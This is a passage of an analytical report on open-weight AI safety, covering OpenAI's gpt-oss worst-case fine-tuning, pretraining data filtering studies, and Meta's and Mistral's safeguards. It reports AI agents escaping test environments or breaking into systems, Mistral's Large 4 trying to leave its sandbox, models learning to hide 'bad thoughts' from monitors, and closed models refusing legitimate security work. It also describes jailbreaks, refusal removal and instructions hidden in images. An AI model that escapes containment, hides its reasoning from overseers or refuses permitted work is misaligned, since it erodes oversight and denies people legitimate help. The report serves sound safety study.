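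The evidence on agents is thinner. Mindgard, Frontier and the two government institutes did not measure how easily an attacker can hijack a Kimi agent, nor did Agarwal's audit, which covered jailbreaks, honesty and persuasion, among other subjects. Frontier ran its test itself, so the results don't show whether Moonshot monitors its agents during training. Moonshot's warning about excessive proactiveness suggests that its staff had seen K3 go beyond its instructions.

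Moonshot eventually replied to Mindgard, but only after a call from a journalist. Agarwal sent the company his findings on 6 August and had received no reply when he published four days later. Four days is too short a delay to hold against Moonshot, especially as Frontier's report came out on the same day. It is unclear whether Moonshot has since opened a channel for outsiders to report flaws. Accounts of its reply to the BBC mention the internal review and the talks with Mindgard, but no new channel.

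## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the safeguards that survive in open weights

Moonshot cannot patch the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, even if it responds quickly to a warning. OpenAI accepted the same limit on 5 August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI protects ChatGPT with filters, monitoring and account checks, so gpt-oss is a good test of how much of a closed laboratory's protection can be built into a downloadable model.

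### What a download leaves behind

Many safety rules for AI assume that the developer still controls the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, point out that an open release breaks this assumption. The usual safeguards fare as follows:

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Stay behind on the developer's servers |
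| Monitoring for misuse | Stops, because the developer cannot see the model in use |
| Account checks and bans | Have no effect, because the user needs no account |
| Later fixes | Reach only people who choose to install them |
| Labels that mark output as AI-made | Users can leave them out |
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Filtered training data | Stays in the weights, and an attacker has to teach the model what it missed |

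Z.ai helped write this framework about three months after it published the weights of GLM-5.3, so at least one Chinese developer understands the problem well.

OpenAI tried to help businesses rebuild some of the safeguards they lose with open weights. It put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's written reasoning, because its research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Businesses can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning may also break OpenAI's content rules, so OpenAI advises businesses to filter it before showing it to users.

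OpenAI also offers developers gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier based on one of its internal tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI concedes that a dedicated classifier with enough good training data can outperform it on complex risks. Like Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard offers protection only if developers choose to run it.

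### Refusal training in gpt-oss

As released, gpt-oss refuses harmful requests well. When OpenAI tested it with known jailbreaks on four kinds of harmful request, gpt-oss-120b avoided an unsafe answer 98–99% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI graded the answers itself, and results on known jailbreaks are weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at putting a business's instructions above a user's. In one test, the business told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. The larger gpt-oss model followed the business's instruction 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI could not explain the gap. This weakness matters because a business that runs gpt-oss without OpenAI's filters may rely on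 such instructions instead. OpenAI calls the test "prompt injection hijacking", but it does not measure agent hijacking, because the conflicting instructions came from the user and not from an email or web page.

Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general ability. Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Even well-meant training can erode refusals, as Tse and colleagues note, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the model's safeguards by accident. Most people lack the computing power to retrain the largest open-weight models, but one person can publish an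 altered copy for everyone else to use.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker will modify the model first, so they tried such attacks themselves before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

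The team first removed the refusals. It then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles where the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. It used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

OpenAI tested whether either version would reach the "High" level in its safety rules, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It mainly compared them with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below that level. In biology, it also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

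The biology version of gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but at least one existing model came close on most tests. The cyber version's slight improvement on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error. No model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either area, and OpenAI released it.

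The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. The team did not retrain the Chinese models or give them its browsing tools, so an attacker could get more out of them than the scores suggest. But comparing a new model with existing ones can also understate the danger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not advance the field much. The next developer can cite gpt-oss in the same way, and the best open-weight model can become dangerous through a series of small steps. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers must also consider absolute risk.

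The cyber result is also less reassuring than it looks. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon. Developers try to fix these general faults in every agent, so better agents would probably be better attackers too. K3, released about a year later, could already complete a simulated attack occasionally. Even before the team removed gpt-oss's refusals, the model did not refuse any of OpenAI's cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 had the same gap in its refusals, and in both cases the likely reason is that nothing in the tasks sounded malicious.

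### The outside review

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to three outside reviewers: the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could finish in 14 working days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight.

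METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they meet OpenAI's criteria.

Another critic, the blogger thezvi, objected to the release itself, writing in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures" by publishing the weights. The test addresses this objection only in part. It shows what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in 2025 with training sets they describe as small and incomplete, whereas attackers can keep working on the weights for years.

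### How pretraining data filtering works

If an attacker can remove refusals, a developer may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows from a huge collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested what happens when a developer removes hazardous documents from that collection. The study came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, and AISI. Their method has four steps:

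1. The developer chooses the knowledge to remove. The team chose biology that relates to biological weapons but is safe enough for research, and had a language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Software compares every training document with the list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the collection, and more than 90% passed at this point.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those that it scores as hazardous. This saves harmless texts, such as a school biology lesson that happens to use two of the terms.
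4. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main collection. A looser version applied the classifier to the selected texts used in a final stage of training, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

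### What Deep Ignorance found

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they weren't shown a list of options, but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The team admits that removing so much text may have effects these benchmarks miss.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these methods also failed quickly when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which did not weaken the filtered models' resistance.

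Filtered models still did well on hazardous questions when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding one of the erasing methods helped, but every defence failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such a document can also read it without the model. That is a fair point about single facts, but less so about an agent that can collect and combine many documents.

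It is also debatable how much of a barrier 10,000 steps are. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter would now cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues also think the computing is cheap and expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable text. The hazardous texts they used came from a research project that cost over $200,000, though that sum also paid for the project's tests. The strength of a filter therefore depends largely on how hard the missing material is to find.

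### Confirmation and doubt in 2026

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, without the proteins of viruses. The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost ability, for about $80 with the largest model. An attacker could get the sequences for free from a public database.

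Other researchers have made filters stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, because models also learn from stray passages in harmless texts. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

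Rathi and Radford compared filtering with an erasing method. Undoing the removal of single words took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing the erasure, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering's advantage was far smaller than O'Brien and colleagues found, though the erasing methods and the models were different. Document filtering also made refusals harder to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained the document-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused ordinary questions almost as often.

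Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

All these models are small. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the four studies. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of training data among the unsolved problems.

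*Position* (2026) also warns that developers can use the same filters to suppress information, and that removing a historical event by keyword is easier than removing a broad idea. Chinese developers must already follow political content rules, and a filter presented as a safety measure could also enforce them. Outsiders could check this only if the developer published what it removed.

### Filters in released models

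Several open models, including gpt-oss, were trained on filtered data. OpenAI reused the filters for weapons-related material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did not score clearly lower on biology than o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. This does not contradict Deep Ignorance, because halving a subject's data is much milder than removing it. Wallace and colleagues admit that training gpt-oss on the documents that were filtered out might have made it more dangerous, but their worst-case test did not include this, the most direct attack on the filter.

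Maiwald and colleagues name two biological models with stricter filters. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. They also cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as general models that used filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found that no developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

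### Why cyber skills are harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology, and the three studies from 2026 used medicine or viral proteins. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has worked poorly for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn almost anywhere in its training data.

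Cyber skill falls partly into both groups. Some of it is specialist knowledge, such as published attack code, which a filter could find. But someone who writes an exploit must also read unfamiliar code, work out why a program crashes and test one change after another, as any programmer does. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, illustrates the trade-off between safety and usefulness with coding ability, which is valuable in ordinary work but can also help attackers. A filter strict enough to remove that ability would ruin a coding model, and a mild one would leave most of it in place. Moonshot's filtering of cyber material still left its model close to Mythos 5, which is consistent with this.

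### Release method and nationality

OpenAI knew all the American safety lessons when it released gpt-oss, but it could not include its filters, monitoring or account bans with the weights. Chinese developers that publish weights face the same limit. So when someone jailbreaks a downloaded copy of K3 or GLM-5.3, the missing filter does not show that Moonshot or Z.ai failed to learn from the Americans.

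Open-weight release does not excuse every safety failure, as the jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek's own service showed. Tse and colleagues also want open-weight developers to set lower warning levels than closed-model developers, because open-weight developers lose control of a model once they release it. Any open-weight developer with enough money and staff could run a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

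## Safety practice at Meta and Mistral

Meta and Mistral have the money and staff to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's, and they have easy access to the American safety literature. Meta wrote some of it, and Mistral's three founders worked at Meta and Google DeepMind before founding the company in Paris in 2023. If Chinese developers have weak safeguards because they are Chinese, or because they miss research published in English, these two companies should have clearly stronger ones.

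Meta does better in some ways, mostly with the models it keeps closed. Mistral's public record is about as thin as Z.ai's.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In Seoul in May 2024, Meta, Mistral, Zhipu and other AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. These frameworks set out which capabilities trigger which protections.

Meta met the deadline with its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model that would significantly help attackers cause a catastrophe in these areas, and would stop developing a model if it made such a catastrophe possible and nothing else did.

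Meta announced a replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework adds a section on loss of control, meaning a model acting on its own in ways people could not easily stop. Meta also committed to testing models before and after adding safeguards, and to publishing Safety & Preparedness Reports that include the weaknesses of its tests. Meta says the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models that customers use through an API.

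Equal standards are harder to meet with an open model because Meta cannot count on its filters. It would have to judge the model without them, preferably after trying to train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates that model, a version of Muse Spark with stronger reasoning, at "moderate or lower risk" when it runs inside Meta AI, the company's own assistant. That rating would not cover a downloaded copy.

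In August 2026 Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's board would judge whether new models meet safety criteria the board had approved, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr. He did not think he or anyone else should make that judgement alone. However, he holds most of Meta's voting power and can therefore choose its directors, so this arrangement limits him less than it might seem.

By October Meta was using another name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It is unclear whether the rules changed along with the name.

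Mistral missed the Paris deadline. Red Hot Cyber reported that by December 2025 the company had published material on governance and risk in an online AI Governance Hub. It is unclear whether this material includes the kind of framework with thresholds that Mistral promised in Seoul.

### What the EU code requires

Mistral accepted more specific duties when it signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, criticised the EU's approach to regulation. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta has to show compliance in some other way.

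CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and protect their most advanced models. The chapter asks a signatory to do four main things:

1. Write a safety framework that says which risks it would not accept.
2. Assess each model for those risks and send the EU's AI Office a report on the results and the safeguards.
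3. Report serious incidents to the authorities.
4. Publish summaries of the framework and the model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Only the fourth duty is owed to the public, and only under certain conditions. Mistral could follow the whole chapter and still publish very little, so its sparse public record doesn't prove that it has done no safety work, but other developers cannot learn from any safety work it hasn't published.

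The chapter also applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Mistral does not say in its documents how it classifies its new flagship. The model uses about 52 billion of its trillion parameters at each step. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token, so Large 4 would have reached the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion for V3. Large 4 may therefore have stayed below the threshold in its main training, but the reinforcement learning that followed also counts, and outsiders cannot determine the total without figures from Mistral.

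The AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for freely licensed models, but not for those with systemic risk. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Large 4 came out less than three months later, so the Commission can ask Mistral for information missing from the public documents. A recall would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

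### Which models Meta opens

Meta built its reputation in AI on Llama, whose weights it published. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. Nine months later Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama*, published by DeepLearning.AI, called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built on Llama.

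The closed model came with much more evidence about safety. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, loss of control, how Meta decided to launch the model, and the security of its weights. In Meta's own testing, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). Meta says it tested the model against thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses and that it monitors live traffic. It also trained the model on the reasons behind its safety rules, so that the model would better handle situations the rules did not cover.

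Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* followed in July. It lists the new results next to the first version's where Meta had comparable figures, so readers can see whether a safeguard got better or worse. Such comparisons were hard to make from DeepSeek's published documents and impossible from CAICT's anonymous tables.

Meta's evaluations of the first Muse Spark had found that it lacked the autonomy needed for a serious loss of control. That finding did not prevent the test breach that Meta disclosed in August, which it attributed to a contractor's mistake with the network settings. Capability evaluations do not detect such mistakes, so developers also need to check whether test machines are online.

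Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. It needs less than 20 GB of memory in compressed form, so it runs on an ordinary computer with one good graphics card. Meta trained it on the answers of a much larger model, so it may have picked up some of that model's refusals. Meta says it checked Glimmer against the part of its framework that deals with open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). This statement indicates that the model passed, but not by how much or against which attacks.

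Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion parameters. Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from any US company. Because users can modify open-weight models, Meta gave it additional safety training, and says it met release criteria taken from the newly named framework (Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026)). Meta is right to be concerned about modification, but Mint's article mentions no test in which Meta tried to undo the training. Meta said in April that its protections begin with filtering its models' training data. Filtering would suit an open model better than safety training, but the April post does not say what Meta removes.

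Meta has not published the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder, which it launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The two reasons are hard to separate, since holding back its best model also protects a company's lead. Zuckerberg has meanwhile suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

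In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He cited this as a reason the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in presenting the delay as responsible. His statement is still some evidence that Meta acts on safety concerns. Z.ai had done something similar in August, when it publicly held back weights for safety reasons.

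Meta releases the weights of its weaker models and keeps its stronger ones closed, which reduces the harm people can do with a jailbroken download. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship, so the practice is not limited to American companies.

### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", to customers on 6 October 2026. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, but published them on 29 October. In the meantime, it gave security experts and government authorities a less restricted version so they could test its capabilities. This was a better order of events than with K3, whose weights Moonshot published only days after the government institutes had reported.

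Mistral also gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview, which improved its coding and defensive cyber skills, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If the outside testers worked mainly on the preview, their findings describe a somewhat weaker model than the one anyone can now download. Mistral told reporters that testing with governments and companies had helped improve the model's performance (CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*). The testers' findings about its dangers would be more useful to other developers.

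Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. OpenAI's agents had done the same thing, but by Stock's account the outcome at Mistral was better. Mistral must have had some form of monitoring in place to know about the attempt. But it has given few details, and "tried to go beyond" could mean anything from a blocked web request to a serious attack on the sandbox.

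Stock said it was "impossible to contain access" once the model was out. Mistral warns customers who run Large 4 themselves that they need their own protections. The licence requires anyone who wants to sell the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Mistral. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 includes a security review for very large companies, whereas Mistral's condition appears purely commercial, although it gives Mistral a chance to ask a host about its safeguards.

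Both Meta and Mistral publish guard models that such customers could use. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. In 2024 it added Prompt Guard, a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside data, so it also addresses agent hijacking. Mistral announced Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, in August 2026. Mistral says it outperforms guards up to seven times its size. The Chinese company Alibaba had released its own free guard model, Qwen3Guard, about ten months earlier.

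### What Large 4 refuses

Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among open models. iXBT describes this figure as an average over three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, while news.at describes it as the refusal rate for malicious cyber requests. The iXBT account is more specific and probably closer to what Mistral measured. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests on many subjects, and AgentHarm contains harmful multi-step tasks for agents.

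The average also doesn't show whether Mistral attached jailbreaks to the requests, which is the most important detail. If it did not, 96.6% is a good result but, as V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro showed, weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who makes an effort. The average could also hide a noticeably worse result on one of the three benchmarks if the model refused nearly everything on the other two.

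AgentHarm does not measure agent hijacking either, because the harmful instruction comes from the user.

Large 4 behaves very differently on security work with no openly criminal purpose. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, tested the preview on CyberGym-E2E, which covers security work from start to finish, and it scored 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, and Artificial Analysis noted that both had declined some tasks (Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The American models' low scores reflect their safeguards, not a lack of skill. On DeepsecBench, another test in the same set, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 only 16%.

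Mistral advertises this difference. It says that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, while the two American models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. It argues that "defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real", and that filters in closed models block this step (ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*). It adds that attackers jailbreak the closed models anyway, so defenders need a model of similar ability that will not refuse them.

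GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss had the same gap in coverage, but their developers may not have noticed it or got round to closing it. Mistral knows that its model does this work and regards it as a selling point. Hugging Face's trouble with American models in July supports part of Mistral's case, but the argument is weaker for a download than for a service, where the developer can check who is asking. Mistral does give selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense a specialised variant, and it adjusts its protections using data from live monitoring, but neither measure affects a criminal who runs the public weights on his own machines.

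Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards accordingly. Its public position on catastrophic risk is more dismissive. After executives at American AI companies warned in September that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called such arguments self-serving. The warnings could be correct even if he is right about the executives' motives.

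### Tests by outsiders

There is little independent evidence on the newest models, partly because they were only weeks old in early November 2026. Both companies' models did poorly in older tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 against Cisco's attacks, and Llama 4 Maverick scored below Qwen on HELM AIR. ITPro reported that a later round of jailbreak tests found serious flaws in open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

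The most alarming result for Mistral came from Enkrypt AI (2025), the Boston vendor that had tested R1. It examined two Mistral models that accept images as well as text, and reported that they often gave detailed answers to prompts about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and in one case described how to make a nerve agent persist longer in the environment. The attackers hid their instructions inside image files, so a filter that read only the user's text would have missed them.

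Enkrypt's main finding was that the Mistral models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's to produce content about the sexual exploitation of children (Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*). Like CAICT's figure of a 200% rise, this ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Enkrypt also sells the guardrails and monitoring it recommends. Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and Mistral's 2025 models were evidently weak in an area where almost every developer claims to be strict. Mistral commented on the findings in an update to the article. Large 4's refusal figure suggests improvement, but different testers ran different tests, so it is unknown how large the improvement is.

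Outsiders may also now have less reason to look for flaws in Western open models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for uses of language models. Among papers that used several model families, the share that included Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. Mistral's share fell to 12.1%, while Qwen's reached 62.1%. These figures cover all research that uses language models, not just safety research. But if researchers choose models for safety tests in roughly the same way, they are more likely to find a weakness in Qwen than the same weakness in a Mistral model.

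### What nationality and language explain

| Lesson | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Test refusals against public jailbreaks, add filters | Tests Muse Spark against thousands of adversarial scenarios; filters its own services; publishes guards | Reports 96.6% refusals, attack method unclear; filters its API; publishes a guard |
| Test dangerous capabilities and publish | Detailed reports on closed Muse models; reports a pass for the open ones | Gave governments and experts early access; has publicised cyber scores |
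| Harden agents against hijacking | Publishes Prompt Guard | No clear evidence |
| Monitor agents under test | Missed a breach caused by a contractor's settings | Says it stopped an attempt to leave the test environment |
| Answer outsiders who report flaws | No clear evidence | Commented on Enkrypt's findings |

Mistral's results look much like Z.ai's. Both companies published impressive cyber scores, released a model's weights some time after announcing it, ran filters on their own services, and said little about what their safety tests had found. Both companies' models did exploit or security work that the American closed models refused. Mistral's founders had worked in Western laboratories and the company publishes in English, so ignorance of the literature does not easily explain its choices. That makes ignorance a doubtful explanation for Z.ai's similar choices too.

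Chinese developers sometimes disclosed more than Mistral did. DeepSeek published R1's embarrassing results without the filter, and Alibaba published how much ability a small Qwen model lost through safety training. Mistral's single average for Large 4 is harder to learn from.

An explanation based on nationality fits Meta a little better. Meta is American, it published its framework on time, and its reports on Muse Spark are more thorough than anything Z.ai or Moonshot published with a model. But the same company, working in the same country and language, released Llama 3.1, whose refusals Cisco's attacks almost always overcame. Meta's documentation improved when it stopped releasing the weights of its best model and began to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. Its models had also become more capable by then, so it is hard to tell whether the change in business,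 the rising risk or outside pressure mattered most.

Two companies are a small sample and do not show that nationality has no effect. Chinese developers work under content rules that Meta and Mistral don't face, and the EU can now demand documents from Mistral that perhaps no authority is requesting from Moonshot. A company's home country can matter through its regulators even if it has little effect on what its engineers know.

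The Western and Chinese markets also overlap. In August 2026, having released no new model since May, Mistral began offering its customers models from other developers, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

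## Researchers who change country and models trained on US answers

Mistral's founders learned to build models at Meta and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies also hire from American labs, and researchers who move bring skills that aren't recorded in papers. Safety habits might also reach China through the answers of American models, which Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese developers of using to train their own. Both routes probably transfer technical ability, but there is much less evidence that they transfer safety practices.

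### What safety staff know that papers leave out

A safety paper usually gives the method and final scores, but few of the failed attempts and small judgements behind them. Researchers call this unwritten part tacit knowledge.

A red-team set is the collection of harmful requests that staff use to attack their own model before release. Anyone can download HarmBench's 400 requests, but it takes experience to know what a real attacker would ask, how to make a request look like ordinary work, and how to grade a half-useful answer. A developer who copied only CAISI's openly malicious requests would have missed the exploit work that GLM-5.2 did without refusing.

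Filters need similar judgement. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, but whoever runs one must still decide how suspicious a message has to look before the filter blocks it. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and 100 of them are dangerous. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, it stops about 10,000 of them a day. Adjusting it to wrongly block 0.1% reduces that to about 1,000, but lets more of the dangerous messages through. Someone who has run a filter for a year knows which harmless subjects set it off and which training examples would fix that.

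Interpreting a suspicious training run is probably the hardest of these skills to write down. The developers of the ROME agent first suspected a network setting or an intruder, and only later thought to compare the alerts with their training records. An engineer who had seen an agent misbehave in training would have tried that comparison much sooner. After ROME, there were such engineers in both China and California.

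### Yao Shunyu at Tencent

Two well-known AI researchers share the romanized name Yao Shunyu. One, 姚顺雨, is Tencent's chief AI scientist. He studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and worked at OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026). The other is a physicist who worked on Claude at Anthropic and left for Google DeepMind in autumn 2025.

At OpenAI, Tencent's Yao worked on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. He had earlier helped create ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. This is capability work, which makes models more useful. An agent that reads web pages can be hijacked, so he probably saw how OpenAI tried to protect Operator, but there is no public sign that he built those protections. He also left about ten months before OpenAI's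 agents broke into Hugging Face, too early to take what OpenAI learned from it to Tencent.

His first public statements at Tencent were about products and artificial general intelligence. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) describes him adding agents to the company's messaging apps and arguing for attention to a user's context, such as chat history, instead of chasing benchmarks. In June he spoke of building a long-term organisation in China to pursue artificial general intelligence, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions*.

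At an event in Hong Kong in November 2026, he said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", as Ding and Anderson report. He added that every Chinese company, and any company that releases open models, must take these risks seriously (An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*). He expects biology to be harder to manage than hacking because legitimate and harmful uses are harder to tell apart. Unlike OpenAI, which prefers to keep the strongest models closed, he favours a mix of open and closed models because it gives defenders more tools, according to Inc. Russia.

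Tencent's practice changed over the same period. In April it presented Hy3 preview, its first flagship model under Yao, as its most powerful yet, according to OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm*. In November it released Hy4, whose cyber training it had limited to defensive material. Tencent (2026) also promised to publish system cards, which document a model and its tests, along with the weights. A preview of Hy4 was already the most-used model on OpenRouter in early September, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It is unclear whether the preview had the same limit on cyber training.

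Other causes explain the change at least as well as Yao's arrival does. Moonshot and Alibaba reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities that autumn without him, and the Commerce Ministry had just proposed its export ban. Tencent also had its own security experts long before he came, including the Keen Security Lab researchers who took remote control of a Tesla in 2016.

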